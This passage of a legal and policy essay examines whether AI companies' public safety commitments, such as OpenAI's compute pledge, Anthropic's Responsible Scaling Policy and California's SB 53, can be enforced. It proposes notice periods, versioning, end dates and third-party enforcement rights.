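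Because OpenAI's investors bought privately, they would also have to prove that they relied on the pledge and lost money. A loss would be hard to prove, since the company's valuation has risen several times since 2023. An investor might even have preferred the chips to go to products. If OpenAI lists its shares, its lawyers and underwriters will have to decide whether the prospectus should repeat the 20% pledge, explain it or leave it out. That may be the first time anyone with a legal duty to investigate asks for the figures.

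### Whether the company kept the right to change its mind

A court applying contract law would first ask whether the company had reserved the right to revise its promise. Anthropic had done so in every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had set out who must approve a revision and when it would publish one. A customer who had relied on the policy in general, rather than on a particular version, would have known that Anthropic could replace it. A customer with the 2025 version attached to its contract would be better off, if the contract required Anthropic to follow that version for the whole term.

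OpenAI reserved no such right in its announcement. That would help a plaintiff who had a contract or had relied on the pledge, but the public gave OpenAI nothing in exchange for the pledge. The most promising plaintiffs are researchers, because OpenAI used the same announcement to recruit for the team. Someone who had left a good job to join could argue that they did so because of the promised computing power.

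California law gives such people a possible claim. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the state's supreme court let a man sue his employer for fraud. He had moved from New York to Los Angeles for the job after the company falsely assured him that it was financially strong and the job was secure. A researcher suing for fraud would have to prove that OpenAI made its promise without intending to keep it. A promissory estoppel claim would not require that proof, but the researcher would still need to show a loss that it would be unjust to ignore. A judge might hesitate to find one if the researcher had earned a large salary and owned shares that had since risen sharply in value. A standard employment agreement might also exclude promises made outside it.

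### California makes one document binding

SB 53 removes most of these obstacles for promises in large developers' published frameworks, because it requires the developers to comply with them. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone was misled, relied on the framework or lost money. If a developer's framework commits it to an outside test before every release, skipping the test violates the law.

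The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's share offering raised more than $80 billion, so the publicity from a case might hurt more than the fine.

The law also lets a developer change its framework. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could weaken a rule on the first of the month, release a model under the new rule the next day, and tell the public at the end of the month. This would comply with the law unless the developer made a misleading statement in the meantime.

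It may also be unclear which document SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its February policy said this was to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on its most important measures instead of expanding it to cover every legal duty. That reason is sensible enough, but the separation could leave the better-known promises outside the statute. The attorney general could argue that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. No court is known to have decided the question.

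The duty to comply covers the White House and Seoul promises only if a developer commits to keeping them in its framework. Mentioning them is probably not enough. Anthropic wrote that its 2025 policy "helps satisfy" both sets of commitments, which describes the policy's purpose and adds no duty to keep any promises the policy leaves out.

Anthropic's revised 2026 policy lets the company go ahead partly because others are creating similar risks, provided its board and the trust that elects most of the directors approve. That is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul text, whose promise to stop has no exception for careless competitors. However, the text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did.

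OpenAI's compute pledge would likewise have to be in its framework. However, a new statement that the company gives 20% of its computing power to safety could fall under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### How a promise can end with nobody able to sue

Suppose the company in the running example deletes its sentence about outside testing, without telling anyone, a week before it releases the untested model. It had meant to arrange the tests when it wrote the sentence, which appeared on its website but not in its SB 53 framework or any customer's contract.

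On release day, the company is making no false claim about testing. The attorney general has no framework to enforce. Customers have no contractual promise, and the few who read the page would have to prove that it influenced them. Investors have lost nothing, because nobody has noticed and the share price has not moved. People endangered by the model have no claim unless it injures them. These facts are all ordinary, and together they probably leave nobody with a case worth bringing.

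The result is different if the company had also promised to announce any changes to its policy. Part of the case against Gateway rested on such a promise. Anthropic has made one too, so if it deleted a safeguard from its policy without announcing it, it would break a commitment that is definite, easy to check and still in force.

If a developer quietly fails to keep a commitment, suing should be easier because the false claim stays online, but the failure is hard to discover. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk to be minimal, and it was probably right. But no customer or regulator could have detected either lapse from outside, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

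Much depends on whether employees report violations. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns, and its policy lets them report violations anonymously. If the company confirms a serious violation, it "will" tell its board but only "may" tell the public. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations to the authorities, mainly those who work on the most serious risks. An employee who schedules computing jobs and can see that the safety team's requests keep failing might not be protected.

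### Notice, dates and someone to enforce them

The simplest remedy would be to require notice before a company withdraws a commitment. Anthropic announced its February policy on the day it took effect, and SB 53 lets a developer publish a change after making it. A rule requiring 60 or 90 days' notice would give business customers time to renegotiate, and staff and regulators time to object. The rule would need an exception for urgent changes that strengthen a safeguard. The company would face some delay and a period of bad publicity.

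Dated public versions would help people prove what a company had promised and when. Anthropic already keeps its old policies online and publishes marked-up comparisons with the previous text for smaller updates. By May 2026 it had listed eight versions but had posted no comparison for the rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026, where readers most needed one. OpenAI's compute pledge has no version history, so anyone tracing it has to compare a blog post with later letters and posts on X.

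Fixed end dates would deal with promises that companies quietly drop. The White House commitments of 2023 have none, so nobody can say exactly when a company that has stopped mentioning them has abandoned them. A company could instead promise outside testing for two years, then publicly either renew the promise or let it expire, much as Safe Harbor members had to certify their compliance every year. An end date is not enough by itself. OpenAI's four-year compute pledge also needed a minimum for each year and a published figure.

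The last gap is that no one has a right to enforce the promise. A developer could give that right to a state attorney general, as OpenAI did with some of its promises in 2025, or sign a contract with an independent organisation that agreed to audit it in return. The audit would supply the exchange that a contract needs, and the contract would give the auditor access to records. The contract should also provide for a court order to make the developer keep its promise, because the auditor would have no obvious loss of its own on which to base a claim for damages. Anthropic has moved a little way in this direction. Its trust can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and the company plans roughly annual outside checks on whether it has followed its procedures. But neither the trust nor any reviewer is known to have a contractual right to make the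 company keep a particular safeguard.

Karnofsky raises the strongest objection to enforcing these commitments. He wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later revisions as dishonourable. He also thinks that rigid commitments can misdirect effort, and that Anthropic's promises about protecting model weights may have drawn attention from duller security work that mattered as much. A company that faced penalties for every revision might promise nothing, and the public would lose any benefit the promise would have brought. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against biological misuse, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

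The objection is persuasive against penalties for revising a promise openly, but weak against penalties for concealing the revision, which would hardly burden an honest company. Fixed terms are the difficult case because they do take away the freedom to revise. With a notice period and dated versions, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause pledge in 2026, a few months later than it did. If it had promised in 2023 to keep the pledge for five years, it would have had to wait until September 2028 or admit to breaking its promise. It might also have decided not to make the pledge at all.
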